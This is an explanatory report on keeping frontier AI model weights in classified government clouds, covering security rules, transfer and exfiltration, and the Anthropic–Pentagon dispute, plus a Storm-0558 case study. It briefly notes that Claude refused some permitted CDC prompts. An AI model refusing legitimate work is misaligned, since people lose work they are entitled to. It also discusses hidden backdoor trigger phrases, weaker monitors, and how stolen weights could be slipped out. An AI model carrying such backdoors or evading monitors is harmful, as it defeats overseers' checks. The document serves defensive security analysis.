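DISA reserves IL6 for classified information, according to a copy of its rule in ATO Pathways' *SRG-OS-000480*. A lab can't meet this condition by declaring its weights secret. Under Obama (2009), in *Executive Order 13526*, the order that governs most classification, only an authorized official can classify information, and four conditions must hold:

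- The official has the authority to classify.
- The government owns or controls the information, or somebody produced it by or for the government.
- The information falls into a listed category, such as weapons systems or scientific and technological matters relating to national security.
- The official determines that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can describe the damage.

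An official could make a good case that a frontier model meets the last two conditions. It normally fails the second, because a private company trained it with private money for its own customers. Under the eCFR manual, information that a contractor develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it also incorporates classified information that the contractor had already received. A contractor that thinks its work should be classified can protect it and ask the interested agency, which under Obama's order has 30 days to decide. An ordinary commercial model should not qualify.

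As an exception, a separate law lets the Energy Department classify some nuclear weapons information that private parties produced without government help. In principle, this might cover a model that had worked out weapon designs, but it would be a strange basis for protecting a lab's whole product line.

Commercial models enter classified regions when agencies want to use them. Amazon lists Anthropic's Claude among the models it offers across its government regions. These models are software for the government's work, like an operating system or a database, and don't have to be classified themselves. Running a copy in a classified region leaves the lab's copies in the commercial cloud as exposed as before.

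A lab could get its weights classified by tuning a model on classified documents under a contract, or by training a model for an agency. The weights would then be eligible for a classified region, but the lab could no longer sell that model to the public or let uncleared staff work on it. To keep a commercial model's master copy in a classified region, a lab would need a new arrangement in which the government treated protecting those weights as its own requirement.

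### What Amazon opened in June 2026

Until recently, cleared contractors that wanted to run their own classified work generally had to build and maintain their own computer rooms. On June 30, 2026, AWS opened its Secret cloud to them through AWS Secret Cloud for Industry. Defense contractors, research institutions and other organizations in the National Industrial Security Program can now use it for what Amazon calls "contractor-owned classified workloads". For example, an aircraft company could run simulations of a secret design on its own account, without an agency renting the servers.

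The service has an IL6 authorization and follows the DCSA rules that contractors already use for classified systems on their own premises. AWS guides each company through DCSA's approval and sets up a private line from the company's existing secure facility. The company can then create a new classified environment in days, rather than the months it typically takes to buy hardware and fit out a room, and it pays only for what it uses.

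Northrop Grumman, a large defense contractor, was the first to run work there. Amazon says the company would have spent months buying hardware to run its first workload on its own premises. That workload runs in Secret-East, the only region where Amazon says the service is available. Mitchell's report had placed it in Secret-West, but Amazon's own announcement is the better source.

Dave Levy, who runs AWS's public sector business, said contractors get "their own tenancy within the AWS Secret region," MeriTalk reported. Amazon describes that environment as physically and logically isolated. This fits DISA's rule, which Microsoft summarizes as requiring physical separation between federal tenants and everyone else. A lab's programs therefore probably wouldn't run on the same machines as government agencies' programs. Amazon doesn't say whether contractors share hardware with each other.

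The promise of "days" covers only the time needed to set up computing for a company that already has its clearance, secure room and line. A lab starting from nothing would still have to get all three, and Amazon gives no figure for how long that takes. AWS and the two defense agencies spent several years working out the service itself.

Secret Cloud for Industry lets a cleared lab run its own classified work in the region, such as tuning a model for a Secret program. Before June 2026, the lab would have needed an agency's account or its own approved computer room for that. A lab can't use the region for ordinary commercial work, such as training its next public model, serving paying customers or storing the master copy of its commercial weights, because none of that is classified.

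### A nuclear cloud and a specialist in AI computing

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, announced its own classified cloud on AWS the same day that AWS opened its service to contractors. NNSA (2026) calls it the first cloud with an agency-wide authorization to process Secret/Restricted Data, a category that includes information about nuclear weapon design. It connects the agency's laboratories, factories and other sites, and will support its work on AI for science. An AI lab could use it only as a contractor on NNSA's own programs. But the authorization is evidence that the officials who guard weapon designs now accept a commercial company's cloud software, at least for data up to Secret.

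CoreWeave's offer, announced in July 2026, is closer to what a frontier lab needs, because CoreWeave already rents processors to the biggest AI labs. CoreWeave has a deal with Leidos to run its cloud in accredited data centers. CoreWeave supplies the AI platform, and Leidos supplies what a commercial cloud company usually lacks, including the accreditation and the security design. Constantin says "the constraint is not chips but clearance," which fits a lab's position fairly well. A lab that trains on CoreWeave's commercial cloud might be able to move its software easily, but the companies are building the service for intelligence and defense agencies.

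### How much computing there is

In November 2025, Amazon said it would invest up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for US government customers. Construction was to start in 2026 and add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity across its GovCloud, Secret and Top Secret regions. Cloud companies measure large sites by electrical power because power limits how many chips a site can run.

Not all of Amazon's planned 1.3 gigawatts will go to classified regions. In an AWS conference talk, *Accelerate mission outcomes w/ recent AWS government regions innovations*, Schatzman and Osfeld (2025) described a ten-year investment that covers ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and state and local governments as well as federal ones. Forrester's *What We Saw At AWS re:Invent 2025* adds that some of the capacity will go to commercial regions, and that commercial and GovCloud customers will get capacity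 in 2026. It gives no such date for Secret or Top Secret regions. Konkel reported that Levy still called the 1.3 gigawatts a "goal" in June 2026. Amazon has not published how much of the capacity is running or how it will be divided among the regions.

At 2 to 3 kilowatts per chip, 1.3 gigawatts would run roughly 430,000 to 650,000 AI chips, also called accelerators. The lower power figure is based on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which draws around 130 kilowatts, or 1.8 kilowatts per chip. Cooling and the rest of the data center bring that to at least 2 kilowatts. The higher figure is based on OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, where the developer planned 1.2 gigawatts for eight buildings with up to 50,000 of these chips each, or 3 kilowatts per chip.

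Abilene is also a good comparison because OpenAI trains models there. Amazon's whole government plan is only slightly larger than that one site, and Amazon has to spread it over two GovCloud, two Secret and two Top Secret regions. The table includes an even split among the six only to show the scale, since Amazon has not announced one.

| Site | Power | Accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's government plan, all regions | 1.3 GW | 430,000–650,000 |
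| One of six regions, if Amazon splits it evenly | 0.22 GW | 72,000–108,000 |
| OpenAI's site in Abilene, as planned | 1.2 GW | Up to 400,000 |

These figures are based on all the power going to Nvidia chips. The number of chips would be lower if some of the power went to ordinary processors or commercial regions. Using Amazon's own Trainium chips would raise the number because each draws less power, but each also does less work. The regions also have some computing capacity already, but Amazon doesn't publish how much.

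An average region's share would therefore be about a fifth of one frontier training site, and government tenants would have priority. That probably rules out training a frontier model in a classified region for now, unless Amazon concentrated the new capacity in one place and let a lab use most of it. Government work is also a small part of Amazon's business. Spread over ten years, $50 billion is $5 billion a year, while Amazon planned to invest $220 billion in 2026 alone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Pours $6B Into New US Data Center As Amazon's $220B*).

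Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. One Blackwell chip has nearly 190 gigabytes of memory, so 11 chips could hold a model with 2 terabytes of weights, and handling users' requests would take a few more. The capacity limit would hardly affect a lab that wanted to keep one working copy in a classified region.

A lab that used its best model to automate its own research would fall somewhere in between. If it ran 2,000 copies on 16 chips each, it would need 32,000 chips, or 30% to 44% of the average region's new share in the table. A provider might be able to supply that many, but it would have to plan years ahead or turn other tenants away.

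Building more capacity could now take less time. In December 2026, AWS said it had cut the time to add a data center room from about two and a half years to one, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Reworks Expansion to Add Data Center Capacity in About One*. Classified capacity would presumably take longer, because the government also has to approve the building.

### Price, software and chips

None of the announcements gives a price for computing in a classified region. Amazon's Secret Cloud for Industry charges by use, so a contractor doesn't have to buy servers. Westway's listing has no price, only an option to request a private offer. A lab would need to get a quote, which should also cover the dedicated line, the secure room and the transfer of data into the region.

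The published discounts are small by a frontier lab's standards. AWS offers up to $20 million in credits over three years to help organizations move classified work to the new service. At an assumed $3 per accelerator per hour, the full $20 million would rent about 760 accelerators for a year, and the lab would have to share the credits with every other applicant. A much larger program offers the intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in credits through October 2030, but it applies to their own existing contract with AWS.

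Software, including third-party products, reaches classified regions late. AWS says its program for third-party companies lets them deploy in months rather than years. Amy Belcher, an AWS sales director, told ExecutiveBiz that the program has cut compliance preparation for commercial AI companies "from over a year to just a few months." Both figures come from AWS, which is selling the service, and even a few months is long for a frontier lab, which may change its training and monitoring software every day and release several models a year.

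Amazon says its government regions will offer its own Trainium accelerators and Nvidia hardware, but it doesn't say which generations are in the Secret and Top Secret regions today or how many of each. A lab can check most of the software in advance, because AWS points customers to a public list of the services authorized at IL6 in its Secret cloud. It would have to ask AWS about the chips, and it should request a committed number and delivery date, since a region can support a type of chip but have very few to rent.

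### Britain, Australia and Europe

Other governments have their own arrangements, which a US facility clearance doesn't entitle a lab to use. Australia agreed in 2024 to pay Amazon at least A$2 billion over ten years for a Top Secret cloud for its defense and intelligence agencies. Britain's intelligence agencies reportedly signed a contract with AWS in 2021 to hold classified material inside the country. Much of the British government's other work on AWS is ordinary administration, such as the tax authority's £450 million move out of three old data centers, which Amazon described in June 2026. The European "sovereign" clouds are instead meant to keep data and operations under European control, including in a dispute where an American company might have to cut off service. Forrester notes that Amazon built its European cloud itself, while Google and Microsoft work through partnerships and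 joint ventures with local companies. Amazon's is open to commercial customers, so a lab could rent space there without a sponsor, a clearance or a classified workload. The lab would not get an air gap, because the cloud is reachable from anywhere.

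## What happens to a model placed in a government region

Anthropic's Claude is the best-documented case of a frontier model inside a classified region, because the company and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court over who controlled it. Intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the fullest public account of the arrangement.

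Anthropic supplied Claude as a product for agencies to use. A lab that rented its own space in a region, as cleared contractors can now do in Amazon's Secret cloud, would keep more control because its cleared engineers could log in to the servers. The lab would still face the same barriers to moving files in or out.

### Getting the weights in

A courier can carry weights on a drive into a region with no internet connection, or the weights can pass through a cross-domain system, such as a one-way diode or a data guard. The same system may also carry the provider's software updates.

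In an ordinary file transfer, the receiving computer confirms each batch of data and requests any missing data again. It can't reply across a diode, so the sending computer splits the file into numbered pieces and adds spare data that the receiver can use to rebuild lost pieces. A computer inside the region reassembles the file and compares its checksum with one the lab supplied separately. If the two differ, somebody has to request a new copy by another route, such as a phone call.

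A data diode controls which way data moves, but not what the data contains. Some file formats for weights can include code that runs when an engineer loads the model, so the receiving side should accept only formats that hold nothing but numbers.

The rules in a data guard work best on short messages with a fixed structure, such as a ship's position report. A guard can check that the numbers in a weight file are arranged as expected, but not how the resulting model will behave. The guard also has to stop classified material from leaving the region. A human reviewer may have to read whatever the rules can't settle, but nobody can read a terabyte of numbers. If a lab tuned its model on classified data inside the region, an official would have good reason to refuse to release the new weights.

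The officials who authorize a region also decide which links and drives may bring data into it. Until the handover, the lab controls its copy and can encrypt the files, record who has handled them, and send the key only after the files arrive.

OpenAI had a courier deliver the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, to run on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos operates Venado itself, but the same method would work for a rented cloud region. A courier avoids the network entirely. However, a thief can steal or copy the drive on the way, and once someone plugs a drive into a classified computer, the drive generally counts as classified.

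### How long a copy takes

A one-terabyte file contains 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 10 gigabits (10 billion bits) per second can transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

| Line speed | 1 TB | 2 TB | 0.25 TB (compressed copy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | 27 minutes | 3 minutes |
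| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours | 33 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 44 hours | 5.6 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 19 days | 2.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 185 days | 23 days |

The times are for a line that runs at full speed and carries no other traffic. The last column is there because a thief may not need a perfect copy. Labs often store each weight in 16 bits, and rounding it to 4 bits shrinks the file to a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality.

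A region can slow a thief more than the owner by setting a much lower bandwidth limit on outbound traffic than on inbound traffic, because the owner mostly needs to move weights in and the thief needs to move them out. For example, it could allow 10 gigabits per second inbound and only 1 megabit per second outbound. The outbound line could still carry about 11 gigabytes a day, enough for about two million long written answers at 5 kilobytes each, but a thief would need the whole line for three months to copy a one-terabyte file. The owner would notice the limit only when moving its own weights out, for example after training a model inside the region.

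A slow network connection helps only if someone monitors it, because an undetected thief can wait three months for the transfer to finish. It also does nothing to stop an administrator with physical access, who can carry the weights out on a pocket-sized terabyte drive.

### Testing and installation

Once the files are inside, the cloud providers and the Pentagon decide whether the model goes into use. Each time Anthropic supplied a new Claude model, they ran security tests and their own evaluations before approving it. The testers gave the model prompts that resembled real work, then compared its answers with baseline results and human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. It handed over the model, either to the Pentagon or to a main contractor, and then responded to feedback and requests.

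The lab also relied on other companies to host the model. Palantir, which makes data analysis software, and AWS operated the platforms and cloud services, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). Both probably had administrators who could reach some of the systems around the weights. A lab that places a model through a partner therefore has to consider the partner's insiders as well as the cloud provider's.

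Anthropic also had a Top Secret facility clearance, which the Pentagon's counterintelligence agency granted after 18 months of vetting. The clearance let Anthropic support classified projects, but it didn't give the company access to the deployed model.

### Use

Agencies want a model to answer questions about secret files without learning the secrets. German describes the usual solution, called retrieval-augmented generation. Suppose an analyst who covers Iraq asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system first searches a library that contains only documents she is cleared to read. The model, which runs on secure servers, then uses the relevant passages to write an answer. Many such systems delete the exchange afterward. If she asks about Chinese military technology, the search finds nothing, and the model was not trained on secret reports about China.

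The model's weights don't change while the government uses it, so someone who stole them afterward would get the lab's model but none of the secrets that users had discussed with it. If an agency trained the model on secret data, which the Pentagon has reportedly discussed, the weights could then reveal classified information.

Anthropic couldn't see what users typed or directly observe how the Pentagon used Claude. Its contract barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the company had no technical means of enforcing those limits in the Pentagon's systems. Its only remaining form of control was Claude's training, because a model that has learned to refuse certain requests will do so wherever it runs. In 2025, for example, Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency was using the ordinary commercial version.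 Anthropic worked with its partners and the agency to fix the problem.

### Monitoring

Anthropic's commercial service has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov had only a limited monitor, which gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic couldn't read the scores, and the monitor couldn't block anything or change the model's behavior.

The records that would reveal a theft are also inside the region, including the logs of who opened the weight files and how much data left the servers. If only the provider and the government can read these logs, the lab learns of a theft only when one of them notices it and decides to tell the lab. A lab could negotiate for regular copies of the logs before it hands over the weights, since it would have much less leverage afterward.

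### Updates and withdrawal

Anthropic couldn't send Claude small fixes the way developers update a phone app. It had to train a new model to replace the old one completely, and the replacement needed the same tests and the same approval from the government and the cloud provider. If Anthropic discovered that a certain phrase made the model ignore its training, it could warn the operators but couldn't repair the copy they were running.

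This delay has a security benefit, because an intruder who takes over a lab's systems can't send a tampered model straight into the region. The model would have to go through the tests first. The tests might not reveal the tampering, but they would give the lab time to discover the break-in.

A lab also needs the customer's cooperation to withdraw a model. In an April 2026 court filing, Anthropic said that it could not see a deployed model or technically control it, and had no "kill switch," according to Axios' *Anthropic*. The company had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but it couldn't remove Claude on its own. To be sure a copy is gone, a lab would need proof that the operators had deleted the weights from every server, backup and spare drive. A contract can require a certificate of deletion, but the lab can't easily verify it.

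### The dispute over who controls Claude

In fall 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic began negotiating over GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The Pentagon did so formally on March 3.

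The main justification for the designation was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations, and that the model could "degrade as new data is introduced" and might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused the company of wanting an approval role in operations. He later said its negotiators had told the Pentagon it would need to call Anthropic in real time for an exception to the company's limits. The memo also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of the company's technology in an operation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

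Anthropic told an appeals court in Washington that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was in classified military networks, Newsday reported. Judge Lin found that the government had not rebutted this evidence. In her August ruling, she wrote that the government had backed away from its claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

Anthropic clearly has the better case on remote access. The Pentagon's second argument, that a lab could secretly change a model's behavior before delivering it, whatever the contract said, is harder to dismiss. Government lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque," as quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A developer can train a model to behave differently in response to a particular phrase, and testers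 who don't know the phrase will probably miss the behavior. An air gap doesn't help, because the behavior is already in the weights. But this risk applies to every lab's model, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own. She ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism.

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25 in a parallel case under a different law, upholding the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised a "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

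The majority read "manipulate" in the law as skillfully arranging or controlling something for any reason, hostile or not, so a supplier's openly stated limits on its product can count as a supply chain risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. This account comes from *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court.

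On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in November. A week after the request, 17 former national security officials filed a supporting brief (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*). They argued that this court's reading applies nationwide because Congress gave no other court the power to review such designations. Unless the full court changes that reading, a lab that puts a model in a classified region has to assume that its terms of use could get it excluded.

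### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI reached an agreement for classified work on February 27, the day of the announcements against Anthropic. It published the main terms in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it kept technical controls that Anthropic didn't have.

| Term | Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
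|---|---|---|
| Uses | Contract barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | All lawful purposes, with clauses on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons |
| Safeguards outside the model | Monitor that Anthropic couldn't read | Safety software that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Lab's staff | Responded to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers and safety researchers take part |
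| Where the model runs | Partners' platforms | Cloud only |
| If the customer breaks the terms | No means of shutting the model down | OpenAI may terminate the contract |

Under the cloud-only term, OpenAI doesn't install its models on devices in the field. OpenAI argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, which would need a model on board. The term also helps protect the weights, because there are no copies on vehicles or field computers for an enemy to capture.

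OpenAI's safety software includes classifiers, smaller programs that examine users' requests and the model's answers. OpenAI says it will run and update them to check independently that the Pentagon respects its limits. In a region cut off from the company's offices, its cleared staff would presumably have to do this inside, and new classifiers would have to cross the boundary like any other software. The published terms don't specify whether alerts can leave the region or whether uncleared managers would ever see them. The right to terminate has a similar weakness, because it ends the Pentagon's permission to use the model but somebody inside the region still has to turn the model off.

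OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified AI, including Anthropic's. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater." Both companies were competing for the same customer, so neither is a neutral judge. On paper, OpenAI's terms give a lab more safeguards than Claude Gov did. How well they work depends on how much OpenAI's cleared staff can see, and there is no public evidence about that.

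### The move off Claude

In March, Claude was reportedly the only frontier model on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The Pentagon needed replacements before it could remove Claude. In May it announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use." DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* noted that it was unclear which of the eight already had full authorization. The eight include model makers and suppliers of chips and cloud regions, so the agreements don't mean eight new models were ready to run.

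Michael said the department also wanted open-source models among its options. A model with downloadable weights appeals to a customer worried about dependence because its developer can't take it back. But hosting such a model in a government region doesn't show how well the region protects secret weights, since anyone can already copy the open model's weights.

On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, which put the deadline at about September 1. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, but her order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. By September 10, about 90% of the classified work had moved, Michael told reporters, and he expected the rest to move by the end of the month. All the work on Maven Smart System, the Palantir platform that the military uses to sort and analyze intelligence, had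 moved "months ago," as quoted in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

The Pentagon stopped using Claude, according to a BBC report of October 5 summarized in a Korean news article, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). The article attributes a delay of about two months to the number of systems that contained Claude, while Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) gives the delay as more than one month. The shorter figure must be closer, since the BBC's report came only five weeks after the end of August. These reports do not establish what happened to the weights, because an agency can stop using a model and still have copies in storage.

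The Pentagon had let itself depend on one supplier. In the same week, it called Anthropic an unacceptable risk and required the company to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, according to news reports cited in the court record, the National Security Agency started using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model. Michael later said relying on a single model had been a mistake.

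Still, the Pentagon stopped using Claude about seven months after the designation. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster, though he had an incentive to describe the switch as a success. But an official who used GenAI.mil, the unclassified platform, said that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. The official mostly complained about missing functions, such as building agents, so the hosting environment may have mattered more than the choice of model.

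Anthropic depended on the government too. It had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. It expected the full set of measures to cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, because defense contractors would also have had to drop it. Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government order companies to supply what it needs for national defense.

Anthropic still had its own weights on commercial servers outside the government's control, and could go on serving everyone else. A lab that kept its only master copy in a classified region would be in a weaker position, because the officials it was arguing with could end its clearance, block a transfer out or order a provider to preserve the files. The lab would then have to ask a court for help, and Anthropic's two cases produced opposite rulings within a month. A lab could reduce this risk by keeping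 an encrypted copy at its own site, but it would then have to defend that site as well.

### Government review before release

Labs may soon have to deal with government environments even if they never sell to the Pentagon. In June 2026, Trump ordered officials to create a process for reviewing frontier models before release. On August 4, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies agreed to a voluntary framework at the White House, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). A developer can submit a model for up to 30 days before launch, in a form as close as possible to the finished product.

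During those 30 days, the model would reportedly be held in a high-security environment with detailed logs of all access. The lab's own employees would have limited access to it. Nolan notes that this could restrict a lab's internal use of an unreleased model, a problem earlier proposals often ignored. The restriction would also hinder research at a lab that relies on its newest model for that work.

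The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and present national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that neither term was clearly defined. Under the June order, the NSA director decides which models qualify, and the tests used may be classified. Several parts of the administration will share the review, which appears to exclude open-weight models.

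The administration didn't plan to publish the framework, and what was known in August leaves open the main security question, which is whether reviewers will take a copy of the weights. A "high-security environment" could be a classified region, a government laboratory or a locked-down part of the lab's own cloud. If reviewers only send questions to a model on the lab's servers, the review creates no new copy to steal, but taking the weights would create one in a place the lab may not be able to inspect. A lab would want to settle in advance who can read the access logs, whether it will be told about a breach and how the government will delete the files after 30 days.

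## Storm-0558: how a stolen Microsoft key opened government mailboxes

In May and June 2023, hackers used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge sign-in tokens and read email at the US State and Commerce Departments. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558 and says it is based in China. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government officials and private security experts. The Board interviewed 20 organizations, including Microsoft and its main competitors, and concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred."

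### How a signing key works

The identity system keeps the private half of a signing key secret and uses it to sign tokens. It publishes the public half so that other services can check the signatures.

When a Commerce Department official signs in to her mailbox, Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organizations, issues a signed token identifying her, the mail service, and Entra ID as the issuer. The mail server checks the signature using the matching public key from a list Microsoft publishes online, and opens her mailbox if the signature is valid.

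The mail server checks a token's signature without contacting Entra ID to confirm that it issued the token. This lets a huge number of services check tokens on their own, but they will also accept any token with a valid signature. A thief with the private key can write a token containing the official's address, sign it on his own computer and send it to the mail server. *Compromised Microsoft Key*, by the cloud security company Wiz, explains that the forged token doesn't appear in the customer's records of issued tokens because the forger never contacts the identity system.

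The Commerce Department could not have prevented this by changing its settings. Entra ID checks passwords and phone codes when it issues a token, but a forger skips that step, so even requiring every employee to sign in with a hardware security key would not have helped. The department also couldn't make the mail server check tokens more carefully, because Microsoft writes and runs that software. To keep its messages safe, the department would have had to host its mail elsewhere or encrypt the messages before they reached Microsoft.

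### Why a key from 2016 still worked

Microsoft runs a second identity system, with its own signing keys, for personal accounts such as those on Outlook.com. The stolen key belonged to this consumer system. Wiz found the key's public half in archived copies of Microsoft's list, with a certificate that was issued on April 5, 2016 and expired on April 4, 2021.

Providers rotate their keys, meaning they replace them regularly, to limit the damage if one is stolen. Microsoft had automated rotation for Entra ID but rotated its consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. After the manual process contributed to a major cloud outage in 2021, Microsoft stopped rotating the consumer keys. It had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021 but put this off. It also had no automatic alert for keys that were too old.

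The key still worked after its certificate expired. Its public half stayed on Microsoft's list until sometime between June 27 and July 5, 2023, according to Wiz, and services kept accepting signatures that matched it. In *Microsoft Signing Key Stolen by Chinese*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023) took this as a sign that the system for checking whether keys were valid was faulty.

### How a consumer key opened business mail

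A consumer key should have opened only personal mailboxes. In its first public statement on the intrusion, Microsoft (2023) wrote that consumer and business keys came from separate systems and "should only be valid for their respective systems." Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) explains how that separation failed:

1. In September 2018, Microsoft began publishing consumer and business public keys at one shared address, because customers wanted applications that worked with both kinds of account.
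2. Microsoft gave developers a software library that checked whether a signature matched a published key. The library did not check whether that key was allowed to sign for that kind of account. Microsoft's documentation left this second check to the developers.
3. In 2022, Microsoft's own mail system switched to the shared address. Its developers assumed that the library did both checks, so they didn't add the missing one.

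The mail server would then accept a token for a government official even if it was signed with a key for personal accounts. A second flaw helped the attackers stay in. Once they had an access token for the mail system, they could exchange it for a new one without another forgery.

The key and the validation flaw together let the group open "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world," according to the Board. Exchange Online is Microsoft's mail service for organizations. Microsoft doesn't know when the group found out that the consumer key worked on business mail, and guesses that the group discovered this by trial and error.

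Wiz concluded that the key could also have opened other services that accepted personal accounts, including SharePoint, Teams, OneDrive and customers' own applications with a "login with Microsoft" button. Applications that accepted accounts from only one organization were safe. A lab's internal tool for handling model weights would probably have been safe too, if the lab had set it to accept only its own accounts. Microsoft saw forged tokens only in its mail services, but Wiz pointed out that most other applications kept too few records to show whether forged tokens had been used on them.

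### What the attackers took

The first known break-in was on May 15, 2023. The attackers may have started earlier, but Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days. They used scripts to download messages and attachments, and sometimes sent their requests through servers near the victims to make the traffic look normal.

The attackers got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. At least 391 of the personal accounts were in the United States. The victims included Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, US ambassador to China Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. At the State Department, the attackers broke into 13 accounts and downloaded about 60,000 emails. Some of those accounts belonged to staff preparing Secretary of State Antony Blinken's June 2023 trip to Beijing.

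These numbers are small for a group that could have opened almost any mailbox Microsoft hosted for an organization. Microsoft believes the attackers chose few targets to reduce the risk of detection.

### How the State Department noticed

On June 15, the State Department's security team saw unusual access to its mail. The next day it received several alerts from a rule its analysts had written and named "Big Yellow Taxi." The rule searched the MailItemsAccessed log, which records access to mailboxes, for applications behaving abnormally. It had given false alarms before, and this activity could also have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft that day.

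They had the log only because the department paid for a premium license, which few if any of the other victims had bought. The Commerce Department learned from Microsoft a week later that it had been breached too. Microsoft then switched on the better logging, but it couldn't supply Commerce's earlier records because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told Commerce that the attackers had taken data on June 21, but logs it provided later showed that the intrusion had begun by June 6.

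Buying the license wouldn't have been enough by itself. The Board heard that few organizations analyzed this very large log in detail, and State's team had spent three years learning what normal access looked like. But the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian agencies, reproduced the attackers' method of taking mail and concluded that they could not have used it without leaving traces in the log.

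Microsoft needed ten days to work out what had happened. It first assumed that the attackers had stolen genuine tokens from infected devices, and British investigators acting on its advice spent two days collecting victims' phones and other devices. On June 26, Microsoft discovered that its identity system had never issued the tokens and that they were signed with a consumer key. (The Board says Microsoft canceled the key on June 24, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery two days later.) After the cancellation, no legitimate system was signing with the key, so any new token with its signature had to be a forgery. This helped Microsoft trace the attackers and identify their targets.

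Only Microsoft could identify most of the victims, and some of them took its warnings for spam. Bacon received an email asking him to change his password, thought it looked suspicious, and changed the password without using the link. He didn't learn that hackers had read his mail until the FBI contacted him a month later.

### How the key got out

Microsoft has never established how Storm-0558 obtained the key. It drew up 46 theories, including one that an insider copied the key when Microsoft created it and another that the hackers had a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

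In September 2023, Microsoft published what it called the most probable explanation for the theft. In this account, its consumer signing system crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which contained the key because of a software error. Staff then moved the snapshot from an isolated network to a debugging system on the company's internet-connected network, where Storm-0558 could reach it through an engineer's account. Microsoft admitted that it had no logs of the theft. Wiz's *Storm-0558 Update* praised the company's openness but found that the explanation left many questions unanswered.

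Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key. It realized this soon after publishing the explanation and told the Board in November, but it did not correct the public version until March 12, 2024, after the Board asked about it repeatedly. Microsoft told the Board that the errors were "not material." The Board disagreed, and was clearly right, because customers who read the original explanation would have believed that Microsoft had found and fixed the flaw.

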